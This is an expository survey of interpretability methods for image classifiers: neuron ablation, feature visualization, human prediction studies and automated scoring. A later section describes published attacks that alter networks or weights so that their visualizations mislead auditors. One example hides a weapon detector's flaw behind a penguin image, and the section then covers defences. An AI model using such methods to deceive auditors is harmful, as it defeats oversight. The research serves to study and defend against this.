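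Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim about neurons into one that an experiment could refute. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which can't be tested because "foundation" is undefined. Predicting that a network will contain selective neurons is slightly better, but finding some would not show that they matter. A better hypothesis is that deleting them will lower test accuracy.

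The strongest version of these hypotheses specifies a feature and the images that deletion should affect. If a network needs curve-selective neurons, deleting one should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to that neuron's selectivity for curves. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should lower accuracy more than deleting single neurons.

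Researchers who defend studying single neurons can accept this standard, and some of their work already meets it. Leavitt and Morcos themselves praise *GAN Dissection* for changing groups of units and checking whether particular objects appeared or disappeared.

The proposed comparison between combinations and single neurons has a flaw. If ten curve-selective neurons carry the same information, removing their shared direction would do more damage than deleting any one of them, even though all the information is in individually selective neurons. To test whether the network relies on combinations in a way that single neurons can't account for, researchers would also have to delete all ten together.

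## Testing whether feature visualizations help people predict a unit's response

Feature visualization encourages the kind of intuitive interpretation that Leavitt and Morcos warned about. But if a synthesized image explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Several teams have tested this and found that synthesized images helped people predict responses, but real photographs that strongly activate the unit helped at least as much.

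### Following the gradient

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Chris Olah and colleagues popularized a more refined version in *Feature Visualization*. The network's weights stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the image, usually starting from random noise. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the unit's activation, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

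x_new = x + η ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, ∇a(x) is the gradient, and η is the step size. Suppose an image has two pixels and the activation is 2 × left − right. The gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 brightens the left pixel by 0.2 and darkens the right one by 0.1, which raises the activation by 0.5. In a deep network the gradient changes along with the image, so the algorithm must recompute it at every step. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used 256 steps, while *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) used 2,000 for output neurons of Inception-V3.

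Researchers also choose what to maximize. Maximizing a channel's activation at a single position produces a pattern in one part of the image, while maximizing the channel's average tends to fill the image with repeated patterns. The human tests described below mostly used the average, which can favour a weak response everywhere over a strong response in one place. On a 14 × 14 grid, an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages 0.05, while an activation of 1 everywhere averages 1. The same procedure can also maximize a whole group of units, or an output neuron to show a typical member of a class.

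### Keeping the image legible

Without further constraints, the algorithm often finds noisy patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image between steps. Another is to shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that activate the unit in slightly different positions remain.

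*Feature Visualization* also represented the image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). Adjusting suitably scaled waves instead of separate pixels keeps fine grain from dominating the result. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a stricter version called MACO. It fixes each wave's strength at a value typical of natural images and changes only the wave's phase, which determines where its crests fall. The algorithm can then rearrange fine grain but not add more.

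A learned image generator imposes a much stronger constraint, because the algorithm adjusts the generator's input and so can only produce images the generator can make. These images are more realistic, but, as Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL*, it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Weaker constraints raise a similar problem because they also determine which images the algorithm is likely to find. People can even design a network so that its visualizations mislead.

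VITAL makes a synthetic image resemble real image patches in how it activates the network, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, it collects patches that strongly activate the unit and records how active the channels in earlier layers are on them. It then adjusts the synthetic image until those channels have a similar distribution of activations. It compares two distributions by sorting both and pairing values of the same rank. If a channel's activations are 0, 0, 1 and 5 on real patches but 5, 5, 5 and 5 on the synthetic image, the mean squared difference is (25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5. Reducing this difference discourages endless repetition of the same pattern. VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, because the patches that most activate a beak detector may contain grass that has no effect on it.

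Görgün and colleagues tested visualizations of ResNet-50's output neurons by asking whether image classifiers could recognize the intended class. They used both ResNet-50 itself and CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text:

| Method | Recognized by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
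| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real images | not given | 69.1% |

ResNet-50 misclassified most images that the Fourier method had optimized to excite a particular class. This can happen because raising one class's score does not stop other classes' scores from rising further. DeepInversion, which also matches statistics of the network's activations, avoids this problem but does not visualize units inside the network.

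VITAL also did best in a study with 58 people. They rated how well visualizations matched a class name or image patches that activated a unit, and described some visualizations in their own words. The comparison with patches favours VITAL, because it uses such patches to make its images. All three tasks compared only synthetic methods, so they don't show whether VITAL is more useful than looking at the patches themselves. None of the tasks tested whether people could predict a unit's response.

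### Several images for one unit

A single visualization can miss part of what excites a unit, so *Feature Visualization* added a diversity term. The algorithm optimizes several images together and subtracts a penalty for similarity between them:

total = sum of activations − λ × similarity between the images

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a polysemantic unit's activation is 10 for the best cat image and 9 for the best car image. Two cat images have a total activation of 20, but if their similarity penalty is 3, they score 17. A cat image and a car image with no similarity penalty score 19, so maximizing the score favors finding one of each.

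The method cannot guarantee that the images will show everything the unit responds to, because an image might never get close enough to a car, for example, for the gradient to lead there. A penalty that is too strong could also add differences that have little to do with the unit. If one image shows a cat, another shows a car, and both strongly excite the unit, that is good evidence that it responds to both. If all the images show cats, the unit could still respond to cars.

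### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of whether visualizations help people predict the activations of units inside a network. They used InceptionV1, the network for which much of the method had been developed. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a particular channel and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the one that strongly activated it. To guide the choice, the participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very little. The reference images were either synthetic or natural examples, which were photographs from the dataset.

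Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural examples. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Natural examples also made people more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave the same ranking. With nine reference images of each kind, accuracy was 91% for natural examples and 72% for synthetic images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for natural examples and 64% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than laypeople, which suggests that the lower accuracy with synthetic images was not due to a lack of practice in reading visualizations.

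Critics had also suspected that researchers publish only the clearest visualizations. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between channels picked for their interpretability and channels picked at random. But they tested only nine hand-picked channels, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

A more serious objection is that the test favours natural examples, because people also had to judge natural images. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it doesn't show that people understood what the unit responds to. If a unit responds only to dogs' eyes, its natural examples will mostly show whole dogs, and a participant who wrongly concludes that it detects dogs will still choose the right photograph.

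### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Synthetic images should have an advantage here because they can show an eye without the rest of the dog, while natural examples mix the cause of the activation with whatever tends to appear beside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs. They took an image that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible for a patch of that size, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

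If the unit responds to eyes, a person who understands it should choose the copy with visible eyes, even if much of the dog is hidden. The team recruited 50 crowd workers for each type of reference image. Two of the researchers also did every trial, as an estimate of how well attentive experts could do. Zimmermann and colleagues report these results:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
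|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images therefore helped by only seven percentage points, no more than natural examples did. Given the error bars, the true difference between the two could be about five points in either direction. Synthetic images could still have a small advantage, but there was no sign of the large one that their supposed causal precision would suggest.

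People did better than chance without reference images because the photographs contain clues. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object less covered was right 63% of the time, as was a rule that chose the copy whose patch hid the less varied area. People with visualizations beat these rules by only about four percentage points.

People could easily predict the behaviour of a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on most. The task may have been hard partly because the patches all had the same size and shape, so a patch that covered an eye would often cover much else. Some pairs of patches also changed the activation by similar amounts, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. A more precise intervention might therefore reveal more understanding, though it could help people shown natural examples just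 as much.

### Larger and newer models

Models larger than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might have units that are easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need for polysemantic ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They repeated the choice between two photographs with nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit.

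Accuracy with natural examples was around 80% for all nine models, and no model did better than InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper). The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer did somewhat worse. Natural examples again helped more than synthetic images, even for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. That training made synthetic images more useful than for the ordinary ResNet-50, probably because it left fewer noisy patterns that could excite a unit.

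Comparisons between models are less reliable for synthetic images than for natural examples. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity penalty for each model, but researchers had developed most of the other settings for GoogLeNet. Newer models might yield better visualizations with settings tuned for them. However, the settings cannot explain why newer models' units were no easier to predict from natural examples, which do not depend on them.

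### Replacing the human judges

Running this test with human judges on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the judges with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

Call the strongly activating photograph q₊, the weakly activating one q₋, and the two sets of reference images E₊ and E₋. The average similarity between a photograph q and a set E is s(q, E). For each photograph, the method calculates how much closer it is to the strongly activating set than to the other:

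d(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

It then converts the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(c × [d(q₊) − d(q₋)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 0.5, and c is a constant that the team fitted to a small share of the human results. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to E₊ and 0.3 to E₋, while q₋ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then d(q₊) is 0.3, d(q₋) is −0.1, and the difference is 0.4. If c were 5, p would be σ(5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.88. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such choices.

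The MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Random variation in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The team also used the MIS to pick the units in two models that should be easiest and hardest for people, then tested people on them. People found the units picked as easiest much easier than those picked as hardest. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the team made the prediction before collecting the data.

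With this score, the team could compare more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine-model study had found no such relationship for natural examples, but nine models are too few to detect it reliably.

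As a ResNet-50 trained, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones. Class selectivity in early and middle layers also rose and then fell in the ResNet-50 training experiments described earlier, although the two changes may have different causes.

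A high MIS means that a unit's most activating images look alike and differ from its least activating ones, but the unit may not respond to a meaningful object. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The main analysis used natural photographs as the reference images, so it measures how well photographs predict a unit's response, not how good its feature visualizations are.

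*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) automated a different judgement by asking a vision-language model whether a single feature explains all of the 20 images that activate a neuron most. The model also received maps of where the neuron fires in each image. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a crowdsourced study with people to compare five methods of describing vision neurons in words, and reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

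### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that the choice between two photographs is flawed because people can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. If the weakly activating reference images all show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, a participant can correctly choose the other without knowing what strongly activates the unit.

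To measure this, the team replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had seemed slightly more interpretable, at 83% compared with 80% for the transformer. Subtracting these baseline scores reverses the order, leaving about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer.

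Small differences between models in the earlier studies are therefore unreliable. The MIS has the same weakness, because it also compares photographs with the weakly activating set. But elimination cannot explain the whole advantage of natural examples over synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they showed only strongly activating images, without counterexamples.

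Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two open tasks, in which people click where they think a feature appears in a new image or describe the feature in words. Participants see natural examples, maps of where the feature is active, and a MACO visualization together, so the results don't show how much the MACO visualization contributes.

To avoid polysemantic units, the team also tested directions instead of single units. They found the directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. But an exploratory analysis in the MIS paper found no systematic difference in interpretability between a layer's original units and the directions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

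On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a vision transformer trained with class labels scored 86. Four newer models of similar size, trained on broader tasks without such labels, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand a feature.

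Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on other tasks across the six models in the study. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be significant, so this result is compatible with the moderate negative correlation across 835 models.

### Weaker activations and importance

Most of these tests use photographs that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly. When Borowski and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs, for example, they drew the strongly activating one from roughly the top 110 of 50,000 images. A person could learn to recognize such images and still know little about how the unit responds to the other 99.8%.

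Zimmermann and colleagues checked this in the 2023 study by using less extreme photographs while keeping the same reference images. Even when the strongly activating photograph was at the 99th percentile, activating the unit more strongly than 99% of images did, accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with synthetic images. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, accuracy with natural examples fell further. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks, so the team saw no sign that the less extreme photographs produced a different kind of response.

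Ignoring weaker activations is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain a network's ordinary behaviour, and Network Dissection has the same limitation. A test could cover more of the activation range by including random images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked 21 people to rate how active a feature would be in each of 16 regions of an image, using five strongly activating images and five random ones. This task is more demanding, but the study covered only two features, tree branches and bodies of water, and took participants 25 minutes on average.

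The tests also do not measure a unit's importance. As in the toy network, changing how later layers use a unit would not affect what the unit responds to, so its MIS and people's accuracy in both choice tasks would stay the same.

Colin and colleagues partly address this by testing the features that contribute most to a model's predictions, as estimated from gradients. These features probably matter, but the researchers did not delete them to confirm this or compare them with unimportant ones, so we cannot tell from the study whether features that people understand better also matter more.

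## Feature visualizations that misrepresent a unit

Synthesized images helped people in these experiments predict a unit's response at least somewhat. But a visualization can show something unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) deliberately altered networks to produce such visualizations. They also looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered network and asked what anyone can infer about a unit from the image that excites it most.

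### Networks built to deceive

The team's first method relies on the fact that synthetic images look unlike photographs throughout the optimization, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small network to tell the two apart, and it was right 99.49% of the time. They then used this detector to build a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a donut as its visualization:

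A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

A is the new unit's activation, D and F are the activations of the network's existing donut and feather units, and k is a large constant. E is the detector's output, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Suppose k is 100. On a photograph of a feather, with F = 8 and D = 1, the first term is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and the second is 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. During visualization E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. Following the gradient then moves the image towards a donut.

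The team attached such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and gave each unit the visualization of another unit 100 places away. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a visualization show the Mona Lisa by storing the picture in the weights of an extra filter.

Their second method needs no detector, because visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the team added a filter to each of the 512 units, with a bias negative enough that the filter outputs zero on photographs. Suppose the filter's weighted sum never exceeds 20 on a photograph but reaches 100 during optimization. With a bias of −20, the filter adds nothing to the unit's activation on photographs and up to 80 during optimization. Once optimization raises the activation enough, the added filter determines the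 picture. All 512 visualizations became nearly identical, but the network's accuracy did not change, and its predictions stayed the same on almost 16,000 images from two other datasets.

### Synthetic and natural images in an unaltered network

Even in an ordinary network, an image can excite a unit without resembling anything the unit normally responds to. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the example of an unrecognizable, noisy image that a classifier labels "bell pepper". Unconstrained optimization produced that image, but a network may also process legible visualizations differently from photographs.

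Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualized output units, because each of these has a known class to detect. If a visualization of the cat unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the team computed the Spearman correlation between the activations that two images produce, and put the result on a common scale:

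similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.3, the similarity is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25. For the class "cat", a score of 1 means the visualizations resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means they resemble cat photographs no more than pizza photographs do.

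The comparison covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each. Similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third, so the two kinds of image start to activate similar units only near the output. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Synthetic images might fail this test simply because they are unlike the training images. To check this, the team repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains none of the network's classes. Photographs of the same class in these datasets were still more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. Being moderately unlike the training images therefore doesn't explain the result, although the visualizations may be much further from those images than either dataset is.

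Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The mismatch in the middle layers is hard to dismiss, because researchers describe many units there as detectors for object parts, which a good visualization should contain. But part of the mismatch could come from where features appear in the image. The correlation seems to compare activations position by position, since the largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. A visualization that repeats cat faces across the image would then differ from a photograph of one cat in the centre, even if both activated the same channels. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would test this. The experiment also covers only the output units of one network and one visualization method, so visualizations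 of units in the middle layers might do better.

A visualization that passes the test can still mislead. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a grass detector's visualization could show realistic cows on grass. The image would activate the same units as photographs of cows, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

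Suppose a person has perfect visualizations of a unit, showing the inputs that maximize and minimize its activation, and knows both activations. For any other image, they could guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of reading the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error without strong assumptions about the function the unit computes.

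Two functions of one variable, for x between 0 and 1, show why:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both f and g have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but differ everywhere in between. At x = 0.5, f is 0.001 and g is 0.999. If x measures how closely an image resembles the visualization, f and g describe two units with the same visualization, but the first needs a nearly perfect match to respond strongly, while the second responds strongly to a faint resemblance.

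Knowing that the function is a neural network, or even a trained one, does not help, because networks can compute a great variety of functions. Stronger restrictions help to different degrees:

| What is known about the function | What its maximum and minimum guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, consists of linear pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
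| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | Errors of at least a quarter of the range remain possible |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Better predictions, but only if the rate is low |
| It is linear with several inputs | Exact prediction in some cases only |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Exact prediction everywhere |

A limit on the rate of change helps because it prevents sudden jumps. Suppose again that the function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If its slope can never exceed 1, it must be a straight line. If the slope can be as high as 1.5, the value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If it can be as high as 2, the value there could be anything from 0 to 1.

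Feature visualizations of linear functions can be ambiguous too, because the input that maximizes a function doesn't show how much each pixel matters. For example, an image might have a left pixel L and a right pixel R, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The functions 0.9L + 0.1(1 − R) and 0.1L + 0.9(1 − R) are both highest when the left pixel is white and the right one black, and lowest when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, the first function gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

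The theory suggests that people should understand simpler units more easily. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, measuring simplicity by how sharply the gradient turned at the start of the optimization. People were more accurate on units with smaller turns (correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole optimization path deviated from a straight line, was unrelated to accuracy, so the evidence is weak.

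### Deception and human accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the altered networks were built to deceive, and present them mainly as a proof of concept. Anyone who inspects the architecture can also easily find the alterations. The networks still matter for audits, where a company might want to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator.

The human experiments are a stronger objection to the theory. On ordinary networks, people shown synthetic images often picked the more activating photograph well above chance, which they should not have been able to do if a maximum reveals so little. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their theorems concern guarantees. For every unit that a person predicts correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualization that the person would get wrong, and nobody can currently tell in advance which kind they are looking at.

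That answer removes the contradiction, but the two kinds of unit need not be equally common. Training may mostly produce units whose responses fall off gradually as images become less like the visualization, in which case people's guesses would usually be right. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether it does. The human results suggest that training helps only near the top of a unit's range, since people shown synthetic images did little better than chance on less extreme photographs.

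### Attacks that leave the architecture unchanged

Later attacks are harder to spot because they only change a network's weights. They fine-tune a trained network (train it further) with a loss designed to change the visualization while preserving the network's behaviour. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) used this approach to change which natural examples activate a unit most.

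*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) did the same for synthetic images. The attack reshapes the unit's activation in the region between the initial noise and a target picture, so that the gradient always points at the target. Each step then covers a fixed share of the remaining distance. At 10% per step, for example, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Photographs lie mostly outside this region, so the unit can respond to them much as before.

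In a ResNet-50, the attack added the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian to the visualization of the "wolf spider" output and reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 75.1%. The attack worked better in larger networks. Among classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the smallest lost about 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

The team also showed how such an attack could hide a dangerous flaw. They trained a weapon detector on false labels, so that it classified every assault rifle as harmless. An auditor could notice this by finding a feature whose visualization shows a rifle but which counts towards "non-weapon". After the attack, that feature's visualization showed a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and still recognized 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before.

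*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, an attack that changes both the synthetic images and the natural examples used to visualize units. It raises the activations of all units in a layer on images close to a few chosen photographs. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, most units ended up with the same synthetic images and the same natural examples, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

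A visualization misrepresents a unit only if the unit still behaves as it did before the attack. Nanfack and colleagues ranked images by how strongly they activated each unit and compared the rankings before and after the attack. In the last convolutional layer, the rankings remained similar (a correlation of 0.75). In the layer before it, the correlation was −0.28, so the attack had changed the units, and the new visualizations may represent them accurately. Bareeva and colleagues raise the same concern about this attack, so their own loss also penalizes changes to the layer's activations on real images.

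### Defences

Bareeva and colleagues propose checking a visualization against the natural images that most activate the unit. After their attack, about 91 of the rifle feature's top 100 images were still in its top 100, as were about 72 of the wolf spider unit's. None of the rifle feature's top 100 images showed a penguin, so an auditor who looked at them would see that the visualization was wrong.

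This check fails if an attack changes both kinds of image, as ProxPulse does. But ProxPulse also gives most units in a layer the same top images, which is suspicious. Nanfack and colleagues also found that keeping only the 30% of weights that mattered most to a unit's response largely restored its original visualization. They then designed another attack that changes which weights this procedure selects, but the attack worked less well on several units at once.

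Changing the visualization procedure may defeat a particular attack. For example, an auditor could avoid triggering a silent filter by stopping the optimization before the activation exceeds the range seen on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to such measures, as they have with adversarial images. In their tests, some simple changes already failed. The detector still recognized synthetic images made without the usual shifts and rotations, and the silent filters still produced identical pictures when the optimization started from a photograph.

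Newer methods try to keep visualizations closer to natural images, mainly to make them more faithful and legible rather than to resist attacks. VITAL matches activations on real patches, so it should reduce the mismatch in earlier layers, which is close to what it optimizes. But an attack on natural examples could mislead it too, and Görgün and colleagues report that it still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

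Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give up the search for a maximum. They sample from the distribution of natural images after making strongly activating ones more likely:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of a natural image x, a(x) is the activation, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2. If β makes an image ten times as likely for each additional point of activation, these groups make up 32%, 32% and 36% of the sample. The sample includes moderate responses, which maximizing the activation would leave out. In practice the method relies on an image generator to approximate natural images, so it shares the main drawback of earlier methods that used one.

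### What a visualization is evidence for

A feature visualization is good evidence that a pattern strongly excites a unit, since anyone can check by feeding the image to the network. So it can refute a claim that the unit responds only to something else. It gives much weaker evidence about which photographs excite the unit, and almost none about the unit's weaker responses or how the network uses them.

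Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. If an image suggests that a unit detects fur, researchers can test this on photographs with and without fur, including some that activate the unit only moderately. An auditor of a network that someone else trained would have good reason to investigate a feature that counts towards "non-weapon" if its visualization showed a rifle, but would not have good reason to stop investigating just because it showed a penguin.

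## One butterfly unit under many measures

Testing whether a unit detects Monarch butterflies requires a measure of how well it separates photographs of them from other photographs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several such measures to the same units of AlexNet. Some units scored close to the maximum on two popular measures but missed most images of their supposed class or fired on many images of other classes. The paper concludes that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on what counts as a detector and on how rare each class is in the test set.

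### The measures

The team ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels of the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units of fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers after it. Excluding the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look slightly better than they are, since a butterfly that fails to excite the butterfly units is more likely to be misclassified.

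A unit's precision is the share of its 60 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Zhou's team had earlier asked people to label the 60 images and called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels instead.

Localist selectivity is a yes-or-no measure. A unit is localist if every image of one class activates it more than any image outside that class does. Neuroscientists call such a unit a "grandmother cell", after an imaginary neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother.

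Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of this. It is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does, so a localist unit scores 1. If the highest activation for a non-butterfly image is 50, and 8 of 100 butterfly images exceed that, the score is 0.08.

Informedness requires a threshold, above which the unit counts as firing:

informedness = hits / all butterflies − false alarms / all other images

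The first term is the hit rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. Maximum informedness is the unit's highest value across all thresholds and classes. It is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 for a unit that responds equally often to every class. Balanced accuracy, which Bau and colleagues used for their airplane unit, is the same measure rescaled to (1 + informedness)/2.

### The scores of unit fc6.1199

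Unit 1199 in layer fc6 responds to Monarch butterflies, of which the test set has 1,241 images:

| Measure | Score of fc6.1199 |
|---|---|
| Precision (60 strongest images) | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarch butterflies among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |
| Localist | No |

Precision is high because 59 of the 60 images that activate the unit most show Monarch butterflies. But those 59 are under 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 others don't activate the unit at all. Since one of the top 60 images shows something else, recall at perfect precision can be at most 59/1,241 = 0.048.

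Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) also stressed, in the earlier conference paper *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, that the unit's most common response to a Monarch butterfly is 0. This is weaker evidence against the unit's selectivity than it seems, because ReLU units often output exactly 0 while their positive activations spread over a wide range, so 0 can easily be the most common single value. About 94% of the butterflies activate the unit to some degree, compared with about 17% of the other images. The average activation is 39.2 for butterflies and, judging by the selectivity index, about 1.6 for everything else.

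The selectivity index can also be misleading. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The fc7 unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of just 0.11. A unit can even get a perfect index if it responds to a single image and to no others in that image's class.

The index also doesn't show whether a unit responds more to one class than to the next-highest class, because with a thousand classes it mainly compares one class with the average of the others. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the most common class among its top images was "orangutan". Suppose a unit's mean activation is 10 for maypoles, 9.7 for chainsaws and 1 for each of the other 998 classes. The average for all classes except maypoles is about 1, so the index for maypoles is 0.82. The index for chainsaws is 0.81.

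Gale and colleagues suggested in 2019 that these flaws might explain why Morcos and colleagues found selective units unimportant. The flaws can be only part of the explanation, because Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information.

No hidden unit was localist. Jeffrey Bowers, a member of the team, had earlier found many localist units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They appeared when a network had to recall a list of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. He argues that overlapping patterns for several words would blend into an ambiguous mixture, so the network develops separate units for letters or words. AlexNet processes one image at a time, so this problem doesn't arise. The team acknowledges that the networks' difference in size could also explain the result.

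### False alarms and base rates

The figure in the paper that sounds most damaging concerns false alarms. According to Gale and colleagues, over 99% of the images above the butterfly unit's best threshold are not Monarch butterflies. Their methods section, however, defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-butterflies above the threshold. These are two different quantities:

- share of non-butterflies that fire = false alarms / all non-butterflies
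- share of firing images that are not butterflies = false alarms / all firing images

Informedness is the share of butterfly images that activate the unit minus the share of non-butterfly images that do. An informedness of 0.82 means the second share is at most 0.18, so the figure of over 99% must be a percentage of the images that activate the unit.

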